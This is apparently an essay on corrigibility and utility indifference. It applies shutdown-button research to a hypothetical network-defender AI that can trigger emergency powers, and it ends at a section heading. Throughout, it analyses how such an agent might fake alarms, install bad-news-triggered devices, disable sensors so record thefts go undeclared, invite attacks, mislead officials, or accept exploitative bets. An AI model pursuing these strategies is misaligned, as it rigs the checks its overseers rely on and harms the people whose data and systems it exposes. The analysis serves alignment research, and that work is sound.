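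So the designers would have to change the compensation, not just give the agent a better decision theory. Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might help. Case-by-case compensation applies this idea by basing the amount on what the agent could have had in the actual circumstances without a press.

### The defender's device

In the network defender example, a quiet day under normal limits is worth 80 points. Suppose this is an average, with half of quiet days worth 100 points and the other half 60, depending on how much suspicious traffic there is to catch. Wider powers add 10 points to either kind of day. For 2 points a day, the agent can install a device that recognises a 60-point day early and sets off the alarm.

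If the agent leaves the alarm alone, days without a declaration are worth 80 on average. With the device, every day without a declaration is a good one, worth 100 − 2 = 98, so the agent installs it. Declarations rise from 10% of days to 55%, made up of the 10% with attacks and half of the 90% without. Nine out of eleven declarations are false alarms.

A poor day with wider powers is worth 70 − 2 = 68, and a day with an attack is worth 60 − 2 = 58, so days with a declaration average about 66.2 before compensation. The adjustment adds about 31.8 points, so these days still average 98, the same as the other days. Designers who checked only that the two averages were equal would find nothing wrong, even though the agent can disconnect machines and inspect private traffic without approval on more than half of all days.

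This is worse than the corresponding failure of a shutdown button. An agent that presses its own shutdown button after bad luck wastes its work but stops, whereas a defender that sets off the alarm gets permission to do more. Officials might also take the frequent alarms as evidence that attacks have become common, and extend the defender's powers further.

Compensation also makes the agent willing to give up more for the device. The device would gain an uncompensated agent 10 points on 45% of days, so that agent would refuse to give up more than 4.5 points a day for it. The compensated agent would give up any amount below 20. If the device took 15 points a day, the compensated agent would value using it at 85 and honest conduct at 80, even though using it would lower the agent's actual average before compensation from 78 to 67.5.

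In this example, an agent given average compensation still has emergency powers on fewer days than an uncompensated agent, which would raise false alarms daily, but the difference depends on how value is distributed across good days. Suppose one quiet day in a hundred is worth 200 points and the rest about 78.8, keeping the average at 80. A device that set off the alarm on all the quiet days except the 200-point ones would be worth 198 to the agent, which would then have wider powers on 99.1% of days.

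Randomly withholding one declaration in a thousand, so that a declaration is never certain, hardly helps here. It adds a few poor days to the days without a declaration, which lowers the value of the original device only from 98 to about 97.9. The agent would stop wanting the device only if the organisation withheld about three declarations in four, and the emergency rule would then be nearly useless.

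Making the alarm impossible to fake doesn't help much either. The agent could install a device that opened a remote-access service whenever a day started badly, inviting a real attack. If this also lost the agent 2 points and always worked, it would be worth 98 to the agent, the same as the false alarm. Without compensation, the agent would gain nothing from it, since a poor quiet day and a day with an attack and wider powers are both worth 60.

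Soares and colleagues point out that the agent also has a reason to remove any existing mechanism that would press the button after good news. If the programmers tended to shut the agent down after what it regarded as very good news, it would have a reason to change them.

For the defender, the good news might be a real emergency. Suppose a second kind of attack happens on a further 10% of days, leaving 80% quiet. These attacks steal customers' records, which doesn't affect the agent's score, but they also produce so much suspicious traffic that each such day is worth 120 points under normal limits. As long as a sensor detects the attacks, they lead to declarations, and the agent leaves those days out of its calculation. Disabling the sensor lowers its score by 2 points a day but makes those days count again, so its value rises from 80 to (0.8 × 78 + 0.1 × 118) / 0.9, or about 82.4. The attacks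 then continue without a declaration. An uncompensated agent would leave the sensor alone, because a declaration can only add to its options.

### Compensating through a random event

Armstrong's original version of indifference avoids the improbability drive by making the agent indifferent to a random event it cannot influence, rather than to the button press. Suppose the signal from the shutdown button travels along a wire, and a quantum event has a tiny chance of blocking it. Compensation then makes the agent value a press whose signal gets through and a press whose signal is blocked equally.

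In Armstrong's construction, the two cases share the same history up to the random event, so the lottery ticket has already lost in both. The agent is therefore compensated only for the prospects of someone holding a losing ticket, so it gains nothing by pressing the button. Armstrong gave this answer in *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, and the participant who had raised the lottery objection accepted it.

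The defender's alarm could work in a similar way. When it goes off, a random device blocks the declaration one time in a thousand and otherwise lets it through. On days when the declaration gets through, the agent receives compensation based on the days when the alarm went off but the declaration was blocked. A first action is then worth

P(no alarm) × E[u | no alarm] + P(alarm) × E[u | alarm, blocked].

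The table compares this rule with average compensation. Patching and preparation bring the same losses and gains as before, and preparation helps only when the agent has wider powers.

| First action | Average compensation | Random-event version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the alarm alone | 80 | 74 |
| Install the device that follows bad news | 98 | 72 |
| Patch | 79 | 77.8 |
| Prepare | 79 | 73 |

The device is now worth 0.45 × 98 + 0.45 × 58 + 0.1 × 18 = 72, 2 points less than honesty. The calculation still includes poor days and attacks, at the values they have under normal limits. Including attacks gives the agent a reason to patch again. The agent still refuses to prepare, because it plans as if every declaration will be blocked.

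The agent must have no influence over the random event. If it could control the blocking device, it could set off the alarm every day and block the declaration only on good days, and the improbability drive would work again.

Soares and colleagues note that even with a secure random event, the agent acts as if it had false beliefs and accepts bad gambles. Armstrong himself explains why in the forum discussion. The agent counts a reward promised for the unlikely result as if it were certain and ignores a reward promised for the likely result, and it treats losses the same way.

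Suppose the agent offers a businessperson a bet and then presses its own button. If the signal gets through, the agent will hand over everything it owns, and if the signal is blocked, the businessperson will pay the agent ten times as much. The businessperson accepts because the signal is almost certain to get through. The agent offers the bet because it counts only the case where the signal is blocked, and it loses everything when the signal gets through.

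Such bets can make the defender raise false alarms again. Suppose someone offers it 10 points if a declaration is blocked, in return for 50 points if it gets through. At the real odds, the defender loses an average of about 49.9 points per bet, but it counts each bet as a gain of 10. It can only bet when the alarm goes off, so it gives up 2 points to fake an alarm every day and values this plan at 74 − 2 + 10 = 82. An agent can make much the same bet without an outside gambler, for example by scrapping equipment it needs during declared emergencies to save a point under normal limits.

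In the same discussion, Armstrong preferred compensation to changing the agent's beliefs, because an agent with altered beliefs would later see something happen that it had believed impossible. With compensation, the agent's beliefs can stay accurate, and it takes the bet knowing that it will almost certainly lose.

### Indifference and sane betting

Bad bets are not peculiar to these two formulas. Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a forum post, proved that two reasonable-looking conditions cannot both hold for every decision an agent might face, unless its preferences run in a circle. For the defender, with u as its original utility function, they are:

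- *Sane pure bets:* if two actions lead to the same chance of a declaration, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected u.
- *Weak indifference:* if one action has a higher expected u than another given a declaration, and also given no declaration, the agent prefers it.

The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. The agent sends a courier to one country with a bet on who will win. The courier is a persuasive peacemaker, so the country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning. He charges a small fee to carry a bet against that country.

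| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

Suppose the agent initially plans to send the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland. Sane betting requires it to prefer a bet on Southland, because this raises expected utility from 0.1 to 0.8 without changing the courier's destination, and so without changing the chance of each result. Weak indifference then requires it to prefer sending the courier to Southland with that bet, which saves the fee whoever wins. But Southland will now probably lose, so sane betting requires the agent to prefer a bet on Northland. Weak indifference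 then requires it to prefer sending the courier to Northland with that bet, again to save the fee. This is the original plan, so the agent's preferences form a cycle.

No utility function can rank four actions in a circle, so an agent that maximises expected utility must break one of the conditions in some situations. Audere showed that such situations can be constructed for any utility function that doesn't rate all outcomes equally. The 2015 formula violates the sane betting condition. In Audere's example, the agent wants paperclips and can place a sealed bet on its shutdown, to be opened almost a year later. It will accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, however likely the press is.

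One commenter on the proof was willing to accept some unreasonable bets from an AI with a shutdown button, and did not want it to plan for doing well after the button was pressed. Audere replied that an AI built the commenter's way would still bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody would press the button. The commenter's case is weaker for a defender anyway, because the organisation wants the defender to plan for what happens after a declaration.

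Sane betting isn't always desirable either. Another commenter imagined an AI that could raise human intelligence through careful studies, or faster with a virus that also made people love the AI and never want to shut it down. The condition depends on how likely a press is, regardless of how the AI made it unlikely. Both plans involve almost no chance of a press, so the condition favours the virus if it produces more utility.

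Weak indifference can require an agent to manage the news, a flaw that bears directly on emergency grants. Suppose the defender's device uses up 5 points a day. It raises the average for days without a declaration from 80 to 95, and the average for days with one from 60 to about 63.2, so weak indifference requires the agent to install it. Yet the overall average falls from 78 to 77.5. Both group averages rise only because the device moves poor days out of the first group and into the second, where they are better than the days with attacks. A commenter raised the general objection that a shutdown can be evidence of low utility.

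Another approach drops the assumption that the agent has a preference between every two outcomes. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, where a shutdown shortens the course. Together with other conditions, this implies that an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Thornley argues that such agents would be useful and would still let people shut them down.

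A declaration doesn't shorten anything, so a version for emergency grants would instead have to ignore the chance of a declaration. If the agent did this by comparing the averages with and without a declaration, it would still install the device, because the device raises both averages.

Audere recommends breaking one or both conditions in clear, limited ways, so that losses stay within known bounds. For a defender, weak indifference is probably the safer condition to relax. The organisation could let the agent gain slightly from a declaration, provided that the agent reliably loses more by causing a false one. This requires a limit on how much the agent can value wider powers on any one day, which is hard to establish when its designers don't understand its utility function.

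## Compensating the agent case by case

Under average compensation, the agent benefits from the device that follows bad news because the agent is credited with a good day whenever a bad one ends in a declaration. Case-by-case compensation credits the agent only with what it could have had on that same day if nobody had declared an emergency. The agent therefore gains nothing by linking the alarm to bad days, since a bad day is worth the same to it whether or not the alarm goes off.

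### Karl's repair

The idea comes from a discussion on the forum LessWrong. So8res (2014), in *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, announced the corrigibility paper by Soares and colleagues. So8res is the forum name of Nate Soares, its first author. A commenter called Karl proposed a different payment after a press. Let o be everything the agent observes after its first action a1, including whether anyone has pressed the button. Karl accidentally swapped the labels of the two cases. With the labels corrected, the agent's utility is

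- UN(a1, o, a2) if nobody presses the button;
- US(a1, o, a2) − g(a1, o) + f(a1, o) if somebody does.

Here g(a1, o) is the highest US the agent can still reach with its second action, and f(a1, o) is the highest UN it could have reached from the same position. The 2015 formula averages over all cases without a press, whereas f and g depend on the case that actually occurred.

In the coin example, an agent whose coin has landed tails could have had 0 utils without a press, so a press also leaves it with 0. Building the mechanical arm is worth 5 utils, the same as watching the coin, so any effort the arm requires makes building it worse than watching.

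Karl explained to another commenter that the agent now plans like a UN-maximiser that believes it would keep pursuing UN even after a press, and no longer plans as if nobody will press the button. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid a press or to arrange one after bad news.

Both terms have to come from the actual case. The commenter lackofcheese first suggested a formula that made the agent maximise the average UN without a press plus the average US with one. Karl pointed out that this agent would manage the news, causing a press after news that was bad for UN and preventing one after news that was bad for US. lackofcheese agreed and revised the formula.

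For an emergency grant, the utility function u stays the same and only the permitted actions change. Without a declaration, the agent's utility is u. After a declaration, it is

u − (best score possible with wider powers) + (best score possible under normal limits),

with both scores calculated for the actual circumstances. As under average compensation, the agent can no longer change the payment once it has its wider powers, so it uses them as well as it can. Its expected u then equals the first amount, the two cancel, and the best score under normal limits remains. A first action is therefore worth the average of that score over all days, with or without a declaration. The defender plans as if a declaration would unlock nothing.

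### The defender's choices

On a day with an attack, the defender scores 60 with its wider powers, and the rule subtracts 60 and adds 20. On a quiet day with a false alarm, it scores 90, and the rule subtracts 90 and adds 80. Honest conduct has an expected score of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74.

| First action | No compensation | Average compensation | Case-by-case compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the alarm alone | 78 | 80 | 74 |
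| Try to fake an alarm | 80.5 | 78 | 72 |
| Install the device that follows bad news | 80.5 | 98 | 72 |
| Patch | 78.6 | 79 | 77.8 |
| Prepare | 78.5 | 79 | 73 |

Only comparisons within a column affect what the agent does. Under case-by-case compensation, the agent would lose 2 points by faking an alarm or by installing the device and gain nothing from either, so it does neither. It patches the network again because attacks now count against it at their full weight. Its expected score from patching is 0.98 × 79 + 0.02 × 19 = 77.8.

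These values are the same as in the random-event version, but the organisation no longer has to block any declarations. The rule also works when a declaration is certain, because it never averages over days without one.

The agent still refuses to prepare. Rehearsals and clean backups raise its score in an attack from 60 to 75 when it has wider powers, but the rule then subtracts 75 instead of 60, so the agent gains nothing and loses a point a day. It would prepare if the same work also helped under normal limits. If preparation raised the normal score during an attack from 20 to 35, it would be worth 0.9 × 79 + 0.1 × 34 = 74.5, half a point more than not preparing. Designers can therefore expect the agent to practise getting quick approval from people, but not working without approval.

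The agent would also give up too much to prevent attacks. With the grant, each attack lowers its actual score by 20 points, from 80 to 60, but the agent counts a loss of 60 because it ignores the help that the wider powers will bring. The patch prevents attacks on 8% of days, so the agent would give up as much as 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 points a day for it, although the patch adds at most 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 points a day to its actual score. If patching took 4 points a day, the agent would still patch, and its actual average would fall from 78 to 75.6.

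Devoting too much to prevention is probably a more tolerable error than refusing to prepare, because the agent's score leaves out what people lose when the agent uses its powers. An avoided emergency may therefore be worth more to the organisation than the score reflects.

The rule breaks both of the conditions that Audere proved incompatible. Sane betting requires the agent to prepare, because preparing raises expected u without changing the chance of a declaration, but the agent refuses. Weak indifference requires the agent to install the bad-news device even when the device uses up 5 points a day. The agent refuses that too, and the designers wanted this second refusal.

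### Why the same correction stops faking and preparation

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a closely related method for what they call a *seamless transition*, in which an agent pursues one reward, R, until a certain time and another, R′, afterwards. Just after the change, the agent receives a single *corrective reward*:

C = V*(R) − V(R′).

V*(R) is the most R that the agent could still have expected, given its actual history, and V(R′) is the R′ that it now expects to collect. Before the change, the R′ that the agent expects to collect and the R′ that the correction will subtract cancel out, so only V*(R) affects its choices. After the change, the correction is in the past, so the agent pursues only R′. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent behaves optimally for R until the change and for R′ from then on.

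In one example, a robot at a concert venue is supposed to give wristbands at the entrance to people it judges old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the visitors are adults, and appearance correctly indicates whether a visitor is an adult two times in three. People check one visitor in a hundred, and the robot loses a point if its wristband decision for that visitor was wrong. A robot that adds its two rewards gives everyone a wristband, earning 0.99 points per visitor, while judging by appearance would earn about 0.5. With the corrective reward, it gives wristbands only to visitors who look old enough, and still serves anyone wearing one.

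The paper also covers a change in how an agent behaves while its reward stays the same, which is closer to an emergency grant. The correction is then the value of carrying on in the old way minus the value of the new way. With the best policy under each set of limits, these are the two amounts in the case-by-case rule. (An agent that can rewrite itself could delete the correction without losing anything, a weakness that belongs with self-modification.)

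The robot's case helps explain why the defender won't prepare. Giving a teenager a wristband at the door benefits the robot only at the bar, and rehearsing how to use wider powers against an attack benefits the defender only after a declaration. In both cases, the agent would be acting before the change in order to do better after it, and the correction cancels whatever it would gain. The formula treats the two cases the same way, although the venue's managers want this result and the defender's designers don't.

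### Indifferent to the declaration, not to the attack

The defender is indifferent to a declaration only when the circumstances are held fixed. It still prefers not to be attacked, because an attack takes it from 80 points to 20 whether or not there is a declaration. Suppose the defender considers opening a remote-access service to invite an attack whenever a day starts badly. Average compensation made this plan worth 98 points. Under case-by-case compensation, the plan is worth 0.45 × 98 + 0.55 × 18 = 54, so the defender keeps the service closed.

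The rule also removes one motive for provoking real attacks. If the organisation gives the agent a bonus for each attack it repels with wider powers, the bonus raises the best score the agent can get with those powers, but the rule subtracts that increase.

But if an agent likes emergencies for their own sake, compensation cannot correct that, because the preference comes from how u ranks the events themselves. Under the new rule, such an agent has no reason to disable the sensor that detects thefts of customers' records, but it still has a reason to invite more thefts, since each one is worth 120 points under normal limits, 40 more than a quiet day.

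Indifference to declarations also doesn't make the agent careful about them. The oversensitive sensor saves half a point of work and is worth 74.5, so the agent still installs it. In the 2014 discussion, a commenter called V_V raised the same problem for shutdown. If the programmers press the button with a remote-controlled robotic arm, an agent that makes paperclips may turn the arm into paperclips without aiming to resist shutdown. Soares agreed and said the paper already described the problem.

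### A walk through London

A comment on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post by Raemon (2025) discussing the arguments of a book on AI risk, illustrates the rule with an example. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will receive £1 for every minute left until midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a button. If anyone presses it, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and a device calculates how long each journey would take from where he is. If the bridge is 20 minutes away and the cathedral 30, the device adds £10 to his reward. Because the device makes up the difference, Bob never has a reason to touch the button.

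Bob also won't prepare for the button to be pressed. He would take the fastest way to the bridge even if a route only one minute longer passed close to both places. The device also takes current traffic into account, so a closed road that adds 15 minutes to the walk to the bridge costs Bob £15 whether or not anyone then presses the button, and he cannot avoid the loss by getting it pressed.

The example becomes an emergency grant if Bob always goes to the bridge but Alice may let him take a taxi when he is injured. The walk takes him 20 minutes if he is healthy and 60 if he is injured, while the taxi takes 5. Without compensation, Bob gains £15 by faking an injury or, leaving aside the pain, by really injuring himself. With case-by-case compensation, the device subtracts the value of the time the taxi saves him. A faked injury then leaves him with the reward for a 20-minute walk, and a real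 one with the reward for a 60-minute walk, so he gains nothing by faking an injury and loses £40 by really injuring himself. Once he has permission, he still takes the taxi by the fastest route, because the deduction is already fixed.

The comment's author thinks this method "fully solves the narrow problem" of switching between two goals at arbitrary moments without giving the AI a reason to control the switch. The author came up with the method independently, then found that it matched Armstrong's indifference with a known adjustment against managing the news. The author therefore wondered why the book treated the problem as open.

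*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects a fixed balance between the two goals because the next setback upsets it. It also rejects a method that leads the AI to manage the news. It reports that workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, produced no really good idea.

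Neither failure affects Bob, because a setback lowers his reward equally with and without a press. The commenter appears to be right about the narrow problem, provided the device can calculate the payment correctly.

Yudkowsky and Soares define the problem more broadly. They wanted an AI that would keep the switching code when it could rewrite itself, and would install the same button in any robots it built. Bob, however, would not spend even a second repairing a broken receiver. Yudkowsky and Soares also regard the button as a stand-in for the more general task of building an AI that learns from people what it should want without manipulating what they tell it. They now wish they had called it the preference-learning problem. An organisation with a defender needs both the narrow solution and part of this larger one, since a defender that never fakes an alarm is of limited use if it lets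 the alarm decay.

### Setting the declaration by hand

"If nobody had declared an emergency" can mean several things, and the compensation depends on which of them the designers choose. Soares answered the 2014 commenters with a formula that uses an *intervention*, written do(...). To intervene on a variable is to set it by hand in the agent's model of the world, ignoring whatever would normally have caused it, and then to work out what follows. The agent's utility becomes

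- UN + E[US | do(press)] if nobody presses the button;
- US + E[UN | do(no press)] if somebody does.

Karl subtracts the value of the actual case and adds the value of the imagined one, but Soares only adds, so both goals always count. This amounts to treating a press as having a fixed probability, which lackofcheese had also proposed, and it gives the agent some reason to prepare.

In Soares's later version of the formula, the agent calculates the imagined value from its model as it stood before the observation. Taken literally, this version still rewards managing the news a little in the coin example. With the arm in place, heads gives the agent 10 utils of UN, while tails leads to a press and an imagined value of 5, which is the average over both results. The arm is then worth 7.5 utils, compared with 5 for watching. To remove this incentive, the calculation has to keep the coin on tails,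 as Karl's does, and change only the press.

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor also developed an approach based on interventions. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* describes an AI that maximises its reward while ignoring any effect it has through one route, such as rewriting the program that calculates the reward. Carey and Everitt call the shutdown version *causal indifference*. It scores each plan by adding the plan's value with the shutdown instruction set one way by hand to its value with the instruction set the other way. This avoids the problem with the coin, because the calculation doesn't depend on any actual press.

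Carey and Everitt prove that, under certain assumptions, causal indifference makes an agent obey shutdown instructions and keep its ability to do so. Unlike their result on the 2015 formula, this one does not require both instructions to be possible. They also note that the method gives the agent no reason to inform the person properly. A defender built this way would not deceive an official to obtain a declaration, but it would also have no reason to correct one who mistook a harmless fault for an attack.

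An agent that ignores the causes of a declaration may make bad predictions. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent might misbehave because it ignores the correlation between the button and everything else, and so gives the actual world a very low probability. A commenter, jessicata, raised the same concern about John Wentworth's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, in which two parts of one AI must agree on every action. One part plans as if the button were set to pressed, the other as if it were set to unpressed. jessicata observed that this AI would bet heavily that the button's state doesn't depend on whether a person presses it, and would lose money to anyone who knew that it does. Another participant suggested adding a third part that bets using the unaltered model, but did not know whether this would bring back the motive to influence the button.

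### Offers that depend on the declaration

Soares had warned that the intervention formula probably had undesirable properties nobody had noticed. Armstrong soon found one, which he called vulnerability to blackmail. Suppose someone is certain to press the button, and a stranger offers the agent 2 units of UN if the button is not pressed, in exchange for 1 unit now. The agent is certain to lose by accepting, but whether it accepts depends on the wording of the deal.

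Suppose an attack has begun and the alarm is sounding, but the system has not yet unlocked the defender's wider powers. The designers calculate the compensation by imagining that the powers stay locked and everything else stays the same.

In one wording of the offer, the stranger gives the agent 2 points if the alarm is silent. In the imagined case, the alarm is still sounding, so the stranger gives nothing. The agent counts 20 − 1 = 19 points for accepting and 20 for refusing, so it refuses.

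In the other wording, the stranger gives the agent 2 points if the powers stay locked. They do stay locked in the imagined case, so the agent counts 20 − 1 + 2 = 21 points and accepts. The powers then unlock, so the stranger gives it nothing and the agent loses 1 point.

Soares reached the same result by splitting the agent's observation into a variable P, which records whether there is a press, and everything else, including what the agent saw people do. The intervention changes only P, so the agent turns down a deal that depends on what people do but accepts one that depends on P. Soares conceded that the agent is "blackmailable."

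The losses can be large, and they can restore the motive to fake alarms. Suppose that whenever the alarm sounds, someone offers the defender a bet in which it gains 10 points if its powers stay locked and loses 50 if they unlock. The case-by-case rule cancels the loss of 50, because that loss lowers the best score with wider powers by the same amount, but the imagined gain of 10 remains. An honest defender that accepts the bet during real attacks values its conduct at 75. One that also fakes an alarm every day, to be offered the bet more often, values its conduct at 74 − 2 + 10 = 82. This is like the bad bet in the random-event version, except that here the winning case never happens.

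Soares suggested preventing P from causing anything else in the agent's model, so that the agent would act as if no stranger could observe P or respond to it. He thought this would be very difficult to set up and called it a hack. Armstrong noticed that such an offer is unusual in that it exists only because of how the agent's algorithm works, but he did not know how to use that fact safely. A rule against all such deals seemed too rigid to him, and he wondered about a probabilistic version.

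The repair looks even harder for an emergency grant. After a shutdown command, P mainly has to determine which goal the agent pursues. In a grant, other machines have to read P before they let the agent disconnect computers or open private traffic, so P has effects that outsiders can observe. The designers could make the agent's model treat P as affecting only the agent's own permissions, but the agent would then misjudge how an attacker might respond to its new powers.

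Imagining away only the unlocking also produces a strange world. Armstrong's *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* describes people who try to change an AI's goal, find that nothing happens, try again, try to shut the AI down, and panic. In the defender's case, officials would have declared an emergency and found the powers still locked. Suppose they responded by approving all the defender's requests at once, which raised its score on a quiet day from 80 to 85 without any wider powers. Faking an alarm would then be worth 83 on a quiet day, and the agent would fake one, because the compensation cancels the benefit of the powers but not the benefit of people's reaction to the alarm.

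The designers could also calculate the compensation as if the officials had not decided to declare an emergency. Armstrong would prefer this kind of indifference, between people choosing one goal and people choosing the other, but he warns that it brings back the improbability drive. If the officials had seen no reason to declare an emergency, the day would probably have been better. With the bad-news device installed, a day without an alarm is always good, so an agent compensated on this basis would again value the device at 98.

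## Tying the grant to what would have happened without the agent

Compensation cancels what the agent would gain by influencing the declaration, but the agent can still influence it. A second group of methods changes what triggers the grant instead of changing the agent's score. The wider powers then depend on something the agent cannot affect, such as whether an emergency would have arisen if the agent had behaved in some standard way.

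### Riggable events and the robot at the bar

An event is *riggable* if the agent can change its probability, and *unriggable* otherwise. A coin toss is normally unriggable. An emergency declaration, even one made by an official, is riggable if the defender can fake an alarm, mislead the official or let an attack happen.

The closest published case to an agent that unlocks its own permission is Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert robot, which gives everyone a wristband at the door so it can sell more drinks at the bar. Besides the rewards already described, it loses a point for each drink it serves to someone without a wristband and for each time it asks a visitor for ID.

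Suppose the robot gives everyone a wristband. Half the visitors are under age and people check one visitor in a hundred, so they catch a mistake with one visitor in 200. The robot loses a point on that visitor and sells a drink to each of the others:

199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

If it judges by appearance instead, it is wrong about a third of visitors, and people catch a mistake with one in 300. It sells drinks to half the visitors:

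1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300.

The penalty for a mistake would have to be about 250 times as large before the robot did better by asking young-looking visitors for ID.

Making an event unriggable is not always enough. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that is about to play chess, with a coin toss to decide its colour. The agent is normally rewarded if its side wins, but before the toss it can reverse this so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Either way, there is an even chance that the reward will be for a white win, so that event is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

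A defender could do something similar in a war with attacks on half of all days. Each morning, it could rewire the alarm to sound on quiet days and stay silent during attacks, which would leave the chance of a declaration at 50%. With the scores in the network example, this would lower its expected score. But if the wider powers were worth 60 extra points on a quiet day instead of 10, rewiring the alarm would raise its expected score from 70 to 80.

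Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. A process is *uninfluenceable* if its result depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot change. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

### Following a default policy

The *policy counterfactual* replaces a riggable event X with whether X would have happened if the agent had followed a default policy. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a new agent told to maximise whatever reward it finds written in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its makers instead tell it to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained had they never switched it on, because its own message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

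Let s stand for a possible starting state of the world, such as one in which attackers are about to exploit a known flaw. After a history h of actions and observations, the probability that X would have happened is

Σ P(s | h) × P(X | s, default policy),

summed over all starting states. The second factor describes the default policy, so the agent's actual conduct doesn't enter into it. The first factor changes as evidence comes in, but the agent cannot push its average in either direction. Evidence that might raise an estimate has to come with a chance of evidence that lowers it.

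For the bar robot, Armstrong and O'Rourke choose the default of always asking for ID. Under that policy, a visitor would have a wristband if and only if they were an adult, so the reward for serving a drink now depends on the visitor's age. The robot gains nothing by giving out extra wristbands, and it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. A robot that followed the default would do badly, with an expected reward of −1 per visitor, but the default serves only as a reference.

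To apply the method to the network defender, suppose the default policy is to leave the alarm alone and not to patch. An attack would then arise on 10% of days, and the defender gets wider powers on exactly those days. The table shows its score in each of the four cases.

| | An attack would have arisen under the default | No attack would have arisen |
|---|---|---|
| An attack happens | Wider powers: 60 | Normal limits: 20 |
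| No attack happens | Wider powers: 90 | Normal limits: 80 |

An agent that follows the default is always in the top left or bottom right cell and expects 78 points. Patching loses it one point a day but prevents attacks on 8% of days. Those days move from the top left cell to the bottom left, so an agent that patches expects 0.02 × 59 + 0.08 × 89 + 0.9 × 79 = 79.4 points.

| First action | No compensation | Grant tied to the default |
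|---|---|---|
| Leave the alarm alone | 78 | 78 |
| Try to fake an alarm | 80.5 | 76 |
| Install the device that follows bad news | 80.5 | 76 |
| Patch | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Prepare | 78.5 | 78.5 |

The agent no longer gains anything by faking alarms, and it still has incentives to patch and to prepare. Neither average nor case-by-case compensation preserved both incentives. The agent would now give up as much as 2.4 points a day for the patch, compared with 1.6 under the ordinary emergency rule. It also has a strong reason not to invite attacks. Opening the remote-access service saves half a point but raises the share of days with an attack to 50%. Doing so is worth only 54.5, because the agent has to fight the extra attacks under normal limits.

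However, the powers often come on the wrong days. A defender that patches has them on 10% of days, and four in five of those days are quiet. On those quiet days it gains 10 points a day at other people's expense, in effect an unintended reward for preventing the attack. If the defender misconfigures a server and lets an attacker in, it gets no wider powers, although the organisation needs them as much as in any other attack. An official could then unlock the powers by hand, but the agent would once again have a way to try to rig the trigger, by misleading the official.

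### Choosing the default

The default policy determines how often these mismatches occur. Suppose that without a defender, the network would suffer attacks on 40% of days.

| Default policy | Days with an attack under the default | Value of not patching | Value of patching | Quiet days with wider powers if the agent patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent switched off | 40% | 81 | 82.4 | 38% |
| Agent on, no patching | 10% | 78 | 79.4 | 8% |
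| Agent on and patching | 2% | 74.8 | 78.6 | 0% |

Taken literally, a default of "without the agent" gives the defender wider powers on two days in five. A default of competent work is better because it gives the agent more reason to patch and no powers that it doesn't need. In exchange, the organisation accepts the risk that the agent fails to patch for any reason, such as a late update from a supplier. Attacks then come on a further 8% of days, while the defender is under normal limits. Any precaution beyond the default also again gives the defender wider powers on a few quiet days.

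An experiment by Armstrong and colleagues illustrates how much depends on the choice of default. A simulated agent had to ask a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Its father stood one square away and its mother two, and their answers were independent. The researchers chose walking to the mother as the default policy, which made her answer the correct one by definition. An ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer, and its expected reward, judged by the mother's answer, was 2.45. The agent with the counterfactual rule asked the mother and had an expected reward of 5.0. If the researchers had made walking to the father the default, the ordinary agent would have been right.

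Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true probabilities, and their method changes only its reward. A grant has to open real permissions, so a person or another machine must also judge whether an attack that never took place would have happened under the default policy. The organisation could estimate this roughly by running a small decoy network under that policy, out of the agent's control, and unlocking the powers whenever attackers broke into the decoy. This would work only as long as attackers treated the two networks alike and the agent could not draw them to the decoy.

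Using an estimate creates a further problem, because the formula gives a probability but the organisation must either grant the powers or withhold them. Suppose it grants them whenever the estimated probability reaches 50%. If the agent controls what the investigators see, it can make the evidence look the same on the 10% of days with a genuine threat and on another 10% without one. The estimate is then 50% on those 20% of days and zero on the rest. Its average is still 10%, so the agent hasn't rigged the estimate in the formal sense, but it gets the wider powers twice as often and its expected score rises from 78 to 79.

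The organisation could instead unlock the powers at random, with a probability equal to the estimate. The agent would then have the powers on 10% of days however it arranged the evidence. Blurring the evidence would lower its expected score to 76.5, because it would lack the powers during half of the real attacks, so it would prefer the investigators to have clear evidence.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to rigorously settle a great deal in advance. That requirement suits emergencies poorly, because they tend to differ from what anyone planned for.

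### Ignoring effects through one channel

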